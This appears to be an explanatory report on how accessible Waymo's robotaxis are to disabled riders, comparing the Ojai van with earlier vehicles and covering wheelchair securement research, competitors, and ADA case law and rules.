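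Using the van may be harder for a blind rider when it is stranded. Evinced reports that after the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Erik Knaresboro of the group Streets of Equality asked how a blind rider in a stopped robotaxi would know where the traffic was and whether it was safe to get out. An agent with a camera view could answer both questions, but many riders may call at once during a citywide failure. Waymo gives 60 seconds as its typical time to answer a call, not as a guarantee.

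## What does the Ojai change from the cars Waymo used before?

Waymo's passenger service started with the Chrysler Pacifica, a minivan, and moved on to the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. The Ojai now runs alongside the Jaguar. The two cars differ most in how a disabled rider gets in, sits down and closes the door, while the app, announcements and remote help are much the same. The Ojai has sliding doors, which the Pacifica also had but the Jaguar lacks.

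Production of the Jaguar ended in December 2024 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), but Waymo still had about 1,000 on order in January, and InsideEVs (2026) reported that these could stay in service for years.

### The three vehicles side by side

In this table, "not found" marks a missing detail. It does not mean that the vehicle lacked the feature.

| | Chrysler Pacifica | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
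|---|---|---|---|
| Side doors | Hinged in front, sliding behind | Hinged | Sliding |
| Opening from outside | Not found | Handle that pops out | Button |
| Who closes the door | Not found | The rider | Probably a motor |
| Floor | Not found | Not found | Completely flat |
| Step-in height | Not found | No figure found | No figure found, but reportedly lower than the Jaguar's |
| Handle for boarding | Not found | Not found | At least one, on a seat |
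| Braille | Not found | Not found | Yes, in an unstated place |
| Controls for passengers | Four physical buttons | Screen | Three screens, voice assistant |
| Passengers | Not found | Up to four | Up to four |
| Rear legroom | Not found | No figure found | About a foot more than the Jaguar |
| Trunk | Not found | No figure found | Similar to the Jaguar's, according to Waymo |
| Wheelchair ramp | Not found | None | None |

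The Ojai has a lower step and a higher ceiling than Waymo's existing robotaxis, according to the Wikipedia article *Waymo Ojai*. Wikipedia is a weak source for this, but Waymo also describes the van as having a "low step". Someone who can only just manage the Jaguar's step should probably find the Ojai easier. Someone who can't manage the Jaguar at all would need to know the Ojai's step height to judge whether they could board. The higher ceiling should help people with a stiff neck or back, who find it hard to duck and turn at the same time.

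According to the same article, the two vehicles are similar in size. The Ojai's extra room seems to come from its boxy shape and wheels set close to the ends of the van, which leave a longer floor between them. The article also describes the van as having no post between the front and rear doors, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

Sources disagree on whether the Ojai has more luggage space. The May news report *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* says it has more cargo space than Waymo's current vehicles, but Waymo described the trunk as similar to the Jaguar's. Both could be right if the report counted the cabin floor as cargo space. A folded wheelchair has to go in the trunk, so its owner probably gets no extra room for it.

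The Ojai's seats may be worse than the Jaguar's for some disabled riders. TravelSort's *Waymo Ojai* found the upholstery scratchy compared with the Jaguar's smooth leather, and the front seat did not recline as far. This is one person's opinion, and the reviewer doesn't mention a disability. But a rider who has back pain or can't sit upright for long without support may need the extra recline. A rider who slides across the seat when transferring from a wheelchair moves more easily on leather than on rough fabric, though one with poor balance might prefer the fabric's grip once seated.

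### Did these features need a purpose-built vehicle?

Waymo (2026) presents the Ojai as a "rider-first platform" for driverless taxi service, with conveniences built in throughout. There is only weak evidence that disabled riders had to wait for a purpose-built robotaxi to get a low step and a sliding door.

Waymo could not sensibly have given the Jaguar these features, because adding sliding doors or lowering the floor would mean rebuilding the body. But it could have chosen a different consumer car. The Pacifica is a family minivan with sliding doors meant for parents with children and shopping. Zeekr also sells ordinary drivers in China an electric minivan with a similar body for around $40,000.

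The smaller features depend even less on the vehicle. Almost any car can take a braille label and some kind of grab handle, and the Jaguar already has a passenger screen.

The Ojai also differs less from the older cars than "purpose-built" suggests. Zeekr builds the base vehicle, and the supplier Magna then installs Waymo's self-driving system in Mesa, according to Electrek. The Jaguar likewise began as a complete car to which Waymo added its equipment. The Ojai still has a driver's seat, and a cabin without one would be the feature that most clearly depends on having no driver.

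A better argument for the Ojai is that Waymo can order all these features together, in large numbers, in a cheaper vehicle. Herger gives an estimated cost of $98,000 to $115,000 for a finished Ojai, compared with $200,000 for a Jaguar robotaxi. Waymo could buy more vehicles for the same money, which should shorten waits for everybody. But some of the saving comes from cheaper self-driving equipment, including 42% fewer sensors, and Waymo could put that equipment in another car.

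Waymo plans to add the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric car already on sale to the public, to its fleet, although Herger reports very few sightings so far. It has no self-closing doors, according to Dnistran (2025) in *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It's Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors*. Waymo and DoorDash have said that future Waymo vehicles will close their own doors, so either Waymo will modify the Hyundai or the promise does not cover it. Politics could also restrict the supply of Ojais. The United States has banned imports of Chinese cars with connected or self-driving software, and Herger puts the tariff on Chinese vehicles without such software at 127.5%. If Waymo had to rely more on the Hyundai, riders who need a sliding door would have fewer suitable cars.

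### What returns from the Pacifica, and what is new?

The Ojai brings back the sliding doors of Waymo's earlier Pacifica. Waymo may also have first planned the braille for the Pacifica, because the labels it once listed as in development match three of that car's four buttons. It is unclear whether Waymo ever fitted them to the Pacifica.

The Gemini voice assistant is new. So is the screen layout, which Waymo (2026) called the first major redesign in years.

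For a blind rider, the Ojai's screens do not replace the Pacifica's buttons. Based on Waymo's descriptions, passengers in 2026 have more ways to control the ride than they did in 2017, but fewer that work by touch alone.

### The Jaguar's door problem

A Jaguar robotaxi will not move unless every door is fully shut, and it has no motor to shut them. If a passenger walks away from a door that hasn't latched, there is no driver to get out and push it shut, so the car stays where it is, perhaps in a traffic lane, until somebody closes it.

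Waymo has paid people to close doors that passengers left partly open. Dnistran reports that in Los Angeles it offered $20 to $24 per job through Honk, an app that towing companies use. Cesar Marenco, who owns a towing company in Inglewood, was doing up to three of these jobs a week. The problem grew during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, when some passengers abandoned stalled cars without fully closing the doors.

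The reports treat open doors as a problem of careless passengers leaving empty cars, but an open door can also keep some disabled riders from starting a trip. To close a hinged door from the seat, a person has to lean out and pull it hard enough to latch. Someone with weak hands, a painful shoulder or poor balance may not manage it, and someone who has just transferred from a wheelchair may not dare to lean that far. The car then waits with the rider inside. A Rider Support agent can explain the problem but can't close the door, so a companion or passer-by has to do it. Sending someone paid to close the door would presumably take a while, and nothing in the reports suggests that Waymo does this for riders waiting to set off.

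The same door is awkward at the end of the trip. A person on two crutches has to turn around, free a hand and push it shut, often while standing at the edge of the road.

A powered door removes all of this work if it closes as well as opens by itself. Dnistran, writing when the Ojai was still in testing, contrasted its "minivan-like automatic doors" with the Jaguar's doors. This is the clearest evidence so far that the Ojai's doors close themselves.

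A powered door can still get stuck. Marenco freed one robotaxi by removing a seat belt caught in its rear door, a problem a motor would not have solved. A strap, a coat or a dog's lead could block a sliding door in the same way. A blind rider, or one who can't bend down to reach the sill, would need someone to describe the obstruction or move it.

### What stayed the same

Most of what Waymo does for disabled riders is the same in the Jaguar and the Ojai. In its January 2026 filing with California's regulators, Waymo states that its passenger safety policies and procedures "generally apply uniformly" to both cars. The only difference it mentions in how riders get in is that the Jaguar releases a door handle while the Ojai activates a button.

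A rider can therefore expect the same walking directions, melody, horn, coloured letters on the roof, spoken announcements and Rider Support in either vehicle. The service animal rules are also the same. Waymo applied to run both models on the same California roads, at the same hours and in the same weather.

Waymo's filing with the regulator lists the app, the audio, the remote staff and the human-driven wheelchair vans as accessibility features. It does not mention the Ojai's low step, flat floor, handle and braille, which Waymo advertises to the public.

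The main change is the screen layout, which is new for the Ojai. A rider who has memorised where things are on the screens in one model may have to learn the layout again in the other, which is tiring for people with a memory impairment.

### How many of the cars are Ojais?

The first 100 Ojais made up 2.5% of a fleet of roughly 4,000 in May, going by the numbers in Quartz (2026).

In November, about 14% of Waymo's fleet were sixth-generation vehicles, and nearly all of those should be Ojais. This is a rough estimate from two sets of recalls. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems, the kind used in the Jaguar, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Rivers reported that the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles across both generations. The difference is 617 sixth-generation vehicles.

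This estimate is correct only if the number of Jaguars has stayed the same since June. Waymo may have added some of the Jaguars it had on order, which would make the number of Ojais lower than estimated, or retired old ones, which would make it higher. A few of the 617 could also be Hyundais.

An unofficial tracker that Electrek cites gives a higher count. It had already found roughly 500 Ojais in early June, when Waymo had only about 100 ready for riders, but it probably included vans not yet in service.

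The share should rise quickly if Waymo keeps to its plans. Quartz reports that Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, expected thousands of Ojais by the end of 2026, and Herger reports a plan to import 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by then. Not every imported van is in service, however, and the November figure suggests that Waymo was well behind.

### Can a rider choose the Ojai?

A rider who needs the Ojai can't count on getting one. Early riders could reportedly choose between the two models or let Waymo assign one. At launch, Waymo (2026) offered selected riders a free Ojai trip and invited others to sign up as testers, but Hoodline (2026) reported that the van would appear only intermittently in the app.

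It is unclear whether riders could still choose between the two models after the free rides ended in August. Waymo's website lists both as cars people will ride in but doesn't describe a way to pick one. The TravelSort reviewer expected a Jaguar and got an Ojai. Waymo may send the nearest suitable car, but that is only a reasonable guess, because the company has not explained how it decides which model to send.

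The January filing also does not list a preferred model among the app's accessibility settings. Such a setting looks feasible, since the app already shows riders which model is coming and, in some cities, takes requests for a wheelchair-accessible van. Riders who asked for an Ojai would sometimes wait longer, but Waymo already accepts a similar trade-off by letting people choose a shorter walk in return for a longer drive. The setting would also let riders choose a Jaguar if they lean on a hinged door to sit down or need that car's deeper recline.

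Without it, a rider who goes out in an Ojai may not get one for the return trip. If Waymo sent cars at random and 14% were Ojais, about one trip in seven would be in an Ojai, but only about one round trip in fifty would be in one both ways. The chance is zero in a city that has only Jaguars, and higher where the vans are concentrated. At the San Francisco depot where Herger counted about as many Ojais as Jaguars in October, it would be about one round trip in four.

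A rider can check the picture of the car in the app before going outside and, if it shows a Jaguar, ask Rider Support for an Ojai. However, Waymo does not list swapping models among the things its agents can do. Until it does, a person who can board only the Ojai needs to arrange another way home before setting out.

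## Why can a person not ride in the Ojai while seated in a wheelchair?

The Ojai has no ramp or lift, no open floor space for a wheelchair during a trip, and nothing to fasten one to. Wheelchair users can ride only if they can transfer to a seat and their chair folds to fit in the trunk. Other wheelchair users need a different vehicle, which Waymo arranges with a human driver in some cities.

Some folding chairs won't fit either. Waymo's *Trunk access* limits a folded wheelchair in the Ojai to 11.5 by 29.5 by 29 inches (29 by 75 by 74 cm). The limit in the Jaguar is 42 by 12.5 by 36 inches, about twice the volume. A chair that just fits in a Jaguar may therefore be too big if an Ojai comes for the ride home, although Waymo calls the two trunks similar. Fixed push handles or footrests could put a chair over the limit.

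Girnus (2026), in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*, describes Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate whose medically prescribed power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds (176 kg). The Ojai's trunk holds about 200 pounds. A stronger trunk wouldn't help her, because the chair doesn't fold and she can't transfer from it to a car seat or a lighter wheelchair.

Some press coverage has overlooked riders who have to stay in their wheelchairs. Electrek wrote that Waymo was serious about making rides accessible to everyone. EV Magazine went further in *Meet the Ojai*, which gives Electrek's article as its source, and wrote that the low step makes boarding natural for everyone, "including wheelchair users". This is wrong for anyone who has to stay in the chair, since even a low step stops a heavy power wheelchair. Waymo itself says in *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*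 that its human-driven service is for people with mobility disabilities "who cannot ride in our fully-autonomous cars".

### What does an occupied wheelchair need?

A person in a wheelchair has to get up to the floor of the van, pass through the door without ducking, turn, and reach a clear space. Someone or something then has to fasten the chair to the floor and belt the person in.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Specifications for Transportation Vehicles* (1991), known as Part 38, gives detailed specifications for carrying occupied wheelchairs in buses and vans that the ADA requires to be accessible. Its figures are a good measure of how far the Ojai is from being able to carry an occupied wheelchair, whether or not the ADA requires Waymo's vehicles to be accessible.

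Part 38 requires vehicles up to 22 feet long to have only one wheelchair space and 56 inches of headroom, instead of the two spaces and 68 inches required for longer vehicles. The Ojai would easily qualify for the lower requirements, as The Verge Today (2022) gives the prototype's length as 15.4 feet (4.7 m).

| | Part 38, for a van of 22 feet or less | The Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Ramp or lift | Neither |
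| Clear width of ramp | 30 inches (76 cm) | No ramp, and no published door width |
| Load on a lift, or on a ramp of 30 inches or longer | 600 pounds (272 kg) | No ramp or lift |
| Steepest ramp down to the road | 1 inch of rise for every 4 inches of length | No published floor height |
| Doorway height above the top of the ramp | 56 inches (142 cm) | Not published |
| Headroom on the way to the wheelchair space | 56 inches | Not published, but reportedly more than in the Jaguar |
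| Wheelchair space | 30 by 48 inches (76 by 122 cm) | None |
| Strength of the securement | At least 5,000 pounds of forward force per wheelchair | No securement |
| Movement of the fastened chair in normal driving | No more than 2 inches (5 cm) | No securement |
| Occupant belt | Lap and shoulder belt at the wheelchair space | Belts at the van's own seats |

The 600-pound load is less generous than it sounds. Brickl's chair would leave 212 pounds for its occupant.

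Under the slope rule, a small difference in floor height can greatly change how far a ramp must extend. Suppose again that the van's floor were 15 inches above the road. At the steepest slope allowed, a ramp down to the road would extend 5 feet. Beside a 6-inch kerb, the ramp would climb only 9 inches, but Part 38 limits the slope at that height to 1 in 8, so the ramp would extend 6 feet across the pavement. If the floor were 3 inches lower, the limit would be 1 in 6 and the ramp would extend only 3 feet.

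A low floor is an advantage for any future version of the Ojai with a ramp, and so is a sliding door, which wouldn't swing into the ramp's path. But the van would also have to stop where there was enough clear pavement for the ramp and for a wheelchair to line up with it. A tree or a row of parked scooters might keep a wheelchair user from boarding at a kerb where a walking passenger could get in.

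Part 38 requires enough room for a person to get from the ramp to the place where the wheelchair is fastened, but it gives no single figure for turning room. The Ojai's flat floor would help, but a 30-by-48-inch wheelchair space would have to replace at least one of its seats. Part 38 permits fold-down seats in that space for use when no wheelchair is there.

### Batteries under the floor

Companies that convert ordinary minivans for wheelchair users usually cut out the floor and fit a lower one. This gives the seated person headroom and shortens the ramp. Most electric cars have their batteries under the floor, so a converter can't lower it without moving the battery. A ramp that slides beneath the floor needs the same space.

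*Six Things Wheelchair Users Should Know About Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 article in the wheelchair users' magazine *New Mobility*, describes floor batteries as the main design problem. Kent Keyser, a public policy fellow at the United Spinal Association, told the magazine that manufacturers would have to redesign the floor, which would take years. In September 2026, Streetsblog still listed floor batteries as an obstacle to loading ramps.

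The Ojai probably has the same problem. InsideEVs cites reports that it has a 76-kilowatt-hour battery, and a pack that size is almost certainly under the floor.

A battery under the floor makes wheelchair access harder but doesn't rule it out. *Independent Safety for Wheelchair Users in Automated Vehicles* (Klinich, Orton and colleagues, 2022) describes an electric Ford Transit van with batteries under the floor, which the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the self-driving company May Mobility adapted for a government design competition. The team used a lift at the side door instead of lowering the floor. The lift slid out of the way on motorised tracks when nobody needed it, and the wheelchair equipment was bolted to rails on top of the floor.

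A Transit is a much bigger van than the Ojai, with more height to spare, so the same equipment might not fit in Waymo's vehicle. Several people who tested the equipment also said they would strongly prefer a ramp to a lift. But the project shows that being electric doesn't by itself prevent a vehicle from carrying someone seated in a wheelchair.

### Fastening the chair without a driver

In most wheelchair-accessible vans, a driver hooks four straps to the wheelchair's frame, tightens them and then fits the passenger's belt. Many wheelchair users can't do this themselves, because they would have to reach the floor in front of and behind their own chair. The United Spinal Association reports that fastening four straps takes more than 200 seconds and that 75% of wheelchair users say someone has secured them improperly.

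Some people who drive from their wheelchairs can secure them without help, using a bolt under the chair that locks into a station on the vehicle floor. This works well enough in a private car, but a shared taxi would need a station that fits every rider's chair, and the existing systems aren't compatible with one another. The bolt also hangs low and can catch on the ground.

To solve this, researchers have designed a common standard called the universal docking interface geometry. It specifies the shape and position of two attachments on the back of a wheelchair, so that any chair with them can dock in any vehicle with a matching anchor station. In the Michigan van, the rider backs up until the attachments touch the anchor station, then presses a button. Two hooks move outwards and catch the attachments. Each hook moves separately, so the chair doesn't have to be exactly centered. A screen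 in front of the rider shows the anchors from above, and lights at the anchors go off when both have locked.

The belt's own motorised arm holds it out of the way while the rider backs in. The rider then presses a second control, and the arm swings down, lays the belt across the hips and locks to the floor. A person who can't use their fingers can work both controls with a fist.

UMTRI tested earlier versions in its laboratory. In its *Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown and Occupant Restraint System*, eight wheelchair users took less than two minutes on average to enter, dock and put on the belt. In its *Volunteer Evaluation of AWTORS*, ten took just over two minutes. These times are short enough for a taxi service and shorter than the time United Spinal gives for the straps alone.

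In tests closer to a real trip, twelve regular wheelchair users boarded the adapted Transit by the lift, docked in one of two specially equipped wheelchairs, put on the belt and rode for 10 to 12 minutes. Everyone managed to dock in every trial. Getting into position, docking and belting took an average of 89 seconds in the manual chair and just over three minutes in the power chair, including more than two minutes of manoeuvring. Riders in the power chair had to pull forward and line up again five times on average, and one did so nine times, but they would have less room to do this in an Ojai.

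The belt worked less well than the docking. Only about half of the volunteers had an acceptable fit, and the lap belt sat too high in 8 of 31 trials. It caught on armrests and push handles, and almost all of them guided it into place by hand. Klinich and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a more severe disability might not be able to do this.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that the test largely left out the people who most need to ride in their own chairs. Volunteers had to be able to transfer to the study's wheelchairs, and only three of the twelve had used a power wheelchair before. The van also carried a human driver and an experimenter, so the study did not test what happens if the belt jams when the rider is alone.

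With the new attachments fitted, both wheelchairs met all the requirements of a voluntary frontal crash standard. Protecting the rider in a side crash is harder. In the earlier project, computer simulations showed that belts alone would not keep a person in the wheelchair when another vehicle struck the far side, so the researchers designed an additional airbag for the middle of the vehicle.

The biggest practical obstacle is that almost no wheelchairs have the attachments needed for docking. By 2022, UMTRI had designed them for five commercial models over four years. Even if Waymo installed a docking station in every van, few passengers could use it until wheelchair makers added the attachments. Some users also worry about the added weight, which matters a great deal to people who push their own chairs. The Michigan van also kept fittings for ordinary straps, but passengers need a helper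 to use them.

Facing backwards against a padded barrier would avoid this dependence on wheelchair makers. In a study of large transit vehicles reported by School Transportation News, fourteen participants preferred automatic docking, three preferred a rear-facing position and two preferred straps. The three who preferred facing backwards liked that it worked with any wheelchair and needed no added hardware. But a crash throws passengers about more in a small van than in a bus, and Part 38 still requires securement behind the barrier, with stronger securement in lighter vehicles.

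Part 38 itself leaves some room for driverless service, because it allows wheelchairs to be secured automatically and lets the government approve different designs that give equal or better access. But its rules for lifts are written for vehicles with an operator present. Someone must keep pressing the control while the lift moves, and there must be a way to lower an occupied lift if the power fails. A robotaxi company would have to decide whether the rider, a remote agent or a person sent to the scene would do these jobs.

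### Did Waymo have to wait for a manufacturer?

Waymo says it has not found an electric vehicle that is fully wheelchair-accessible and also meets the "very unique specifications" of its self-driving system. Its spokesperson Matthew Walsh gave this explanation in July 2026 to the Council of the District of Columbia, which was considering a bill to allow robotaxis, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. He also said that Waymo is a technology company and doesn't manufacture its own vehicles. A Waymo product manager had given New Mobility much the same answer four years earlier, saying that the company was building "a driver, not a vehicle".

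This explanation fits the Ojai poorly, though it is fair for the Jaguar, which Waymo bought as a finished car. When Waymo announced the partnership in 2021, it described the vehicle as "designed in Sweden specially for autonomous ride-hailing", and InsideEVs reports that Zeekr makes the van exclusively for Waymo. Waymo also takes credit for the van's existing accessibility features in its launch announcement, which describes years of collaboration, with input from riders and community partners. Since Waymo could get a low step and a seat handle into the design, it seems it could at least have asked for a ramp.

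Waymo is also a large customer. It has imported more than 3,200 Ojais, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis despite 102.5% tariffs*, though far fewer seem to be carrying passengers. An order that large should give Waymo some say in whether Zeekr builds a version with a ramp, even if Waymo wanted only a few hundred of them.

Practical constraints may partly explain why Waymo did not design the Ojai for riders seated in wheelchairs. The Ojai shares much of its hardware with other Zeekr models, so Waymo may not have been free to choose the floor or battery. A ramp might have required a taller body and new crash tests. In 2021, no proven system on the market let every wheelchair user fasten their own chair. Waymo has not published the specifications Walsh referred to, or said whether it asked Zeekr for a wheelchair version and how Zeekr answered,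 so outsiders can't tell how much these constraints influenced the design.

Using only electric vehicles also limits Waymo's options. May Mobility had ramps fitted to Toyota Siennas, which are hybrid minivans. Waymo presents its all-electric fleet as part of its commitment to sustainability. That aim is reasonable, but it excludes some of the vehicles that converters already know how to adapt.

Jonathan Rogers, who runs the District's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, objected that taxi companies there don't build cars either, and don't own most of the cars in their fleets, yet the District requires 20% of those fleets to be wheelchair-accessible. The comparison is only partly fair, since a taxi has a driver who can fasten the chair, but it is a better answer to the claim that a company can't be responsible for vehicles it doesn't make.

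Waymo says it is working with manufacturers, researchers and disabled people towards autonomous vehicles that can serve all riders, but it has given no date. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* reports that Waymo has no plans to introduce an autonomous vehicle that takes wheelchairs.

### What have other companies built?

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, came closest to a driverless taxi for people who stay in their wheelchairs. It worked with General Motors and the wheelchair-van maker BraunAbility on a version of its purpose-built Origin with a ramp and a wheelchair space. Michele Lee, a wheelchair user on Cruise's public affairs team, told New Mobility in 2022 that she had rolled into it. The vehicle never reached the public. General Motors stopped funding the project in 2024, according to Wheelchair Travel.

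Cruise's ordinary cars had much the same limits as the Ojai, taking only folding chairs and light manual chairs with detachable wheels. But according to Cruise's *Current wheelchair access*, the chair travelled in the back beside its owner, in the space left by moving the front seat forward. This was better for riders who could lift the chair in from their seat, because they didn't need anyone to fetch it from the trunk.

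Zoox designed its whole vehicle itself, so a supplier's design doesn't explain why its robotaxi can't accommodate wheelchairs. In 2022 the company said it was developing a version that could, but gave no firm timeline. In September 2026, Streetsblog still described the Zoox as unable to accommodate them. On Lucy Greco's ride in Las Vegas, the car often stopped several feet from the kerb, according to Evinced. Even if the car had a ramp, a wheelchair user would then have to board from the road. Controlling the design evidently isn't enough if the company doesn't require wheelchair access from the beginning.

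Tesla made the most direct promise when its spokesperson testified at the same D.C. hearing as Waymo that the company was trying to develop a purpose-built, wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle. Brickl considers this the only meaningful sign of commitment from a robotaxi company so far. But Girnus found no timeline or other specifics, and Brickl told Streetsblog that she had asked Tesla for a date and received no reply.

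In 2022, May Mobility was carrying wheelchair users in self-driving converted Siennas with a backup driver on board, who fastened the wheelchair with a manual system. This is a practical way to secure wheelchairs, and Waymo could copy it by sending an attendant with an accessible van when a rider asks for one. But that would bring back the labour cost that robotaxis are meant to remove, and the attendant could be late or badly trained. Users told May Mobility that its operators needed better training in securing wheelchairs.

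Autonomous shuttles have had ramps for years too. The French company EasyMile makes a fixed-route shuttle with a built-in ramp, and Toyota's e-Palette carried wheelchair users at the Tokyo Olympic and Paralympic Games. Their makers had an easier task than Waymo in one respect, because a shuttle can use a few prepared stops with level, clear pavement, while a taxi has to find somewhere to lower its ramp on almost any street. New Mobility doesn't say who fastened the wheelchairs on either shuttle or whether an attendant was on board.

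## What must Waymo provide for wheelchair users, and what does it provide?

US law forbids Waymo from discriminating against disabled passengers, but it does not clearly require the company to run a robotaxi with a ramp. Waymo lists arrangements for its human-driven, wheelchair-accessible vans in only four cities, and it does not publish how long passengers wait for them or how often they fail to get a ride.

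### What does the ADA require of a taxi company?

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to private businesses, including any company "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people". It covers taxi companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress.

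Uber and Lyft have argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act does not apply to them because they are technology companies that connect riders with independent drivers. Courts have mostly disagreed, most recently in March 2026, when a judge refused to dismiss the Justice Department's 2025 suit against Uber. Waymo's spokesperson has called Waymo a technology company too, but Waymo would have a weaker case because it runs its own fleet, whereas Uber and Lyft say they don't own, lease or dispatch cars.

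Under Title III, a company may not refuse disabled passengers, give them worse service, charge them extra or set conditions that unnecessarily screen them out. It must make reasonable changes to its policies and practices when disabled people need them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. It must also remove physical and communication barriers where "readily achievable", carry service animals, and stow mobility aids.

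The duty to stow mobility aids is awkward for a company without drivers. In 2020, Lyft settled with the Justice Department over drivers who had refused to help load folding wheelchairs and walkers. It agreed that drivers must help unless they are physically unable to, and it paid $42,000 to four riders and $40,000 in penalties. An Ojai has no driver to refuse or give this help, so a rider who needed it would probably have to argue that Waymo should provide it some other way.

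Waymo also offers human-driven wheelchair vans in some places. In its January filing with California's regulators, Waymo states that riders with other mobility needs can hail them too. Someone who can transfer to a car seat but can't lift a folded chair into the trunk could therefore order a van and have a driver there to help.

Charging a fee can also break the law. The Justice Department sued Uber for charging waiting fees to riders who took longer to reach the car because of a disability. Under a settlement, Uber agreed to waive the fees for riders who certify that they need more time, and more than 65,000 users received compensation. Waymo could face a similar complaint if it charged a no-show fee to a wheelchair user still on the way to the car, though its agents can hold a car for a rider who asks.

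### Does the ADA require a company to buy accessible cars?

According to the Congressional Research Service, the ADA "does not require any company to purchase accessible automobiles". The duties the agency describes concern how a company treats passengers and runs its service. A taxi company therefore does not break the law merely by buying ordinary cars.

Waymo may still have to provide accessible rides by other means. Early in a case about wheelchair service, Uber argued that the claim had to fail because the law did not require it to acquire accessible vehicles. The court rejected this argument because the ADA also requires reasonable accommodation, according to *Excerpt from legal brief written in 2018 about rideshare* (2018). For example, Uber could hire a contractor with accessible vans.

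Wheelchair users have often persuaded courts to hear such claims, and some cases ended in confidential settlements. But the Congressional Research Service found three cases that went to trial, and the companies won all of them.

### Why did Uber win in 2022?

One of those three cases was *Crawford v. Uber Technologies* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Three electric wheelchair users in New Orleans and Jackson, Mississippi, had asked Uber to offer its wheelchair van service, UberWAV, in their cities. Uber already offered it in eleven others.

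Judge Richard Seeborg rejected two of Uber's main defences. He found that the request was specific enough to count as a change to Uber's practices, and that it would not fundamentally alter the business, since Uber already hired van operators elsewhere. The remaining question was whether the change was reasonable, given its likely cost and how well it would work.

A van operator quoted Uber $800,000 a year for New Orleans, or about $400 a ride, and $550,000 a year for Jackson, or about $1,000 a ride. That works out to only five or six rides a day in New Orleans and one or two in Jackson. Uber would have paid for vans and drivers by the hour, including waiting time.

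This money would have paid for three vans in each city, running 16 hours a day on weekdays and 10 hours a day at weekends. Seeborg ruled that the cost was too high for a service so much more limited than ordinary Uber rides. In a 2021 case against Lyft, another judge in the same court had rejected a cost of $622 a ride, the lowest estimate in that case.

This reasoning puts wheelchair users in a difficult position, because a small service is too limited to justify its cost and a larger one costs more. Uber could have earned money by letting the vans carry other passengers between wheelchair trips, but then a van would more often have been busy when a wheelchair user needed it.

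Seeborg kept the ruling narrow. He thought the quote might well be inflated, because Uber had asked only one company, a few weeks before the trial, and had not negotiated. But the plaintiffs had to prove that the request was reasonable, and they had no reliable lower figure. He also wrote that courts should treat access to transport as more important than access to a single amenity, such as a museum, and that a future lawsuit over wheelchair service could succeed. Wuellner, Baek and colleagues (2023) read the ruling the same way.

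Lyft also went to trial in New York, in a class action on behalf of disabled people in Westchester County, the state and the country. According to Wheelchair Travel's *Lyft Access Trial Concludes, Verdict Weighs on Judge*, perhaps the plaintiffs' most important hurdle was proving that enough accessible vehicles existed. This is presumably the third trial the Congressional Research Service counted, and if so, Lyft won.

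These rulings give Waymo only partial protection. Uber and Lyft could blame a shortage of drivers with accessible vans, but Waymo chooses its own vehicles. A request for Waymo to develop a robotaxi with a ramp might still fail as too open-ended. The judge in the 2021 Lyft case rejected a proposal that left the company to work out a solution by trial and error.

A request to extend the human-driven vans to another city would be much more concrete. Waymo could still object to the cost and could cite Seeborg's view that providing a service in one city does not oblige a company to provide it in another.

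### Could the rule on new vans apply to the Ojai?

The ADA treats vans differently from cars. It bars a transport company from buying a new inaccessible van unless the company gives disabled people a level of service "equivalent" to everyone else's, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Crawford* also sued under this rule, but Uber won that claim before trial. The 2022 ruling does not explain why. A likely reason is that Uber's drivers mostly use their own vehicles, so Uber is not the buyer.

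Waymo, by contrast, acquires thousands of new vehicles for its own taxi service, so it looks much more like the kind of buyer the rule describes. California requires passenger carriers to own or lease the vehicles they operate, although it has allowed some robotaxi companies to use vehicles that belong to their parent company, according to the *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

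The rule could therefore apply to Waymo if the Ojai is legally a van. Most people would call it one, but Waymo could argue that a four-passenger vehicle about the size of a Jaguar SUV is an automobile. In *Crawford*, Seeborg did not accept that "van" automatically includes minivans, though he was interpreting Uber's vehicle policy, not the ADA.

If the Ojai is a van, Waymo's best defence would be that its human-driven vans provide equivalent service. A court would then need to compare wheelchair users with other riders on how long they wait, where and when they can travel, what they pay and how often they can't get a ride. No court appears to have decided this question for a robotaxi company.

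### How does a rider get a human-driven van?

The vans belong to a partner company that Waymo does not name in its filing. Waymo says the partner's drivers are trained "to industry-leading standards" in working with disabled riders, but does not specify the standards. Riders must be at least 18 to use the service.

The way to order a van depends on the city. Waymo gives these instructions on its help page:

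| Where | How to get a van |
|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | Turn on "Wheelchair-accessible vehicle" in the app's accessibility settings, then request a trip |
| Phoenix | Call Support from the app's accessibility settings, and Waymo orders the van |
| Las Vegas | Call Nellis Cab, Deluxe Cab or Western Cab Company |
| San Diego, Denver and Tampa | No arrangement listed |
| Cities in Texas and Georgia | No arrangement listed |

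Only in San Francisco and Los Angeles can wheelchair users book in a way close to ordinary Waymo booking. In Phoenix, they have to speak to an agent first, which is slower and may be hard for someone with a speech disability. In Las Vegas, Waymo only refers them to local taxi companies, which they could call without Waymo's help.

Waymo may have made arrangements in other cities that it has not yet added to the page, so riders may want to ask Support. They can also try other companies. For example, UberWAV operated in Austin and Houston at the time of the 2022 trial.

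San Diego is a notable omission because California approved Waymo's paid service there in August 2026. In its approved safety plan, Waymo said it was working to expand wheelchair van service within its growing service areas. But it promised the app setting only in "eligible service areas", so it did not commit to having vans in San Diego when the service opened.

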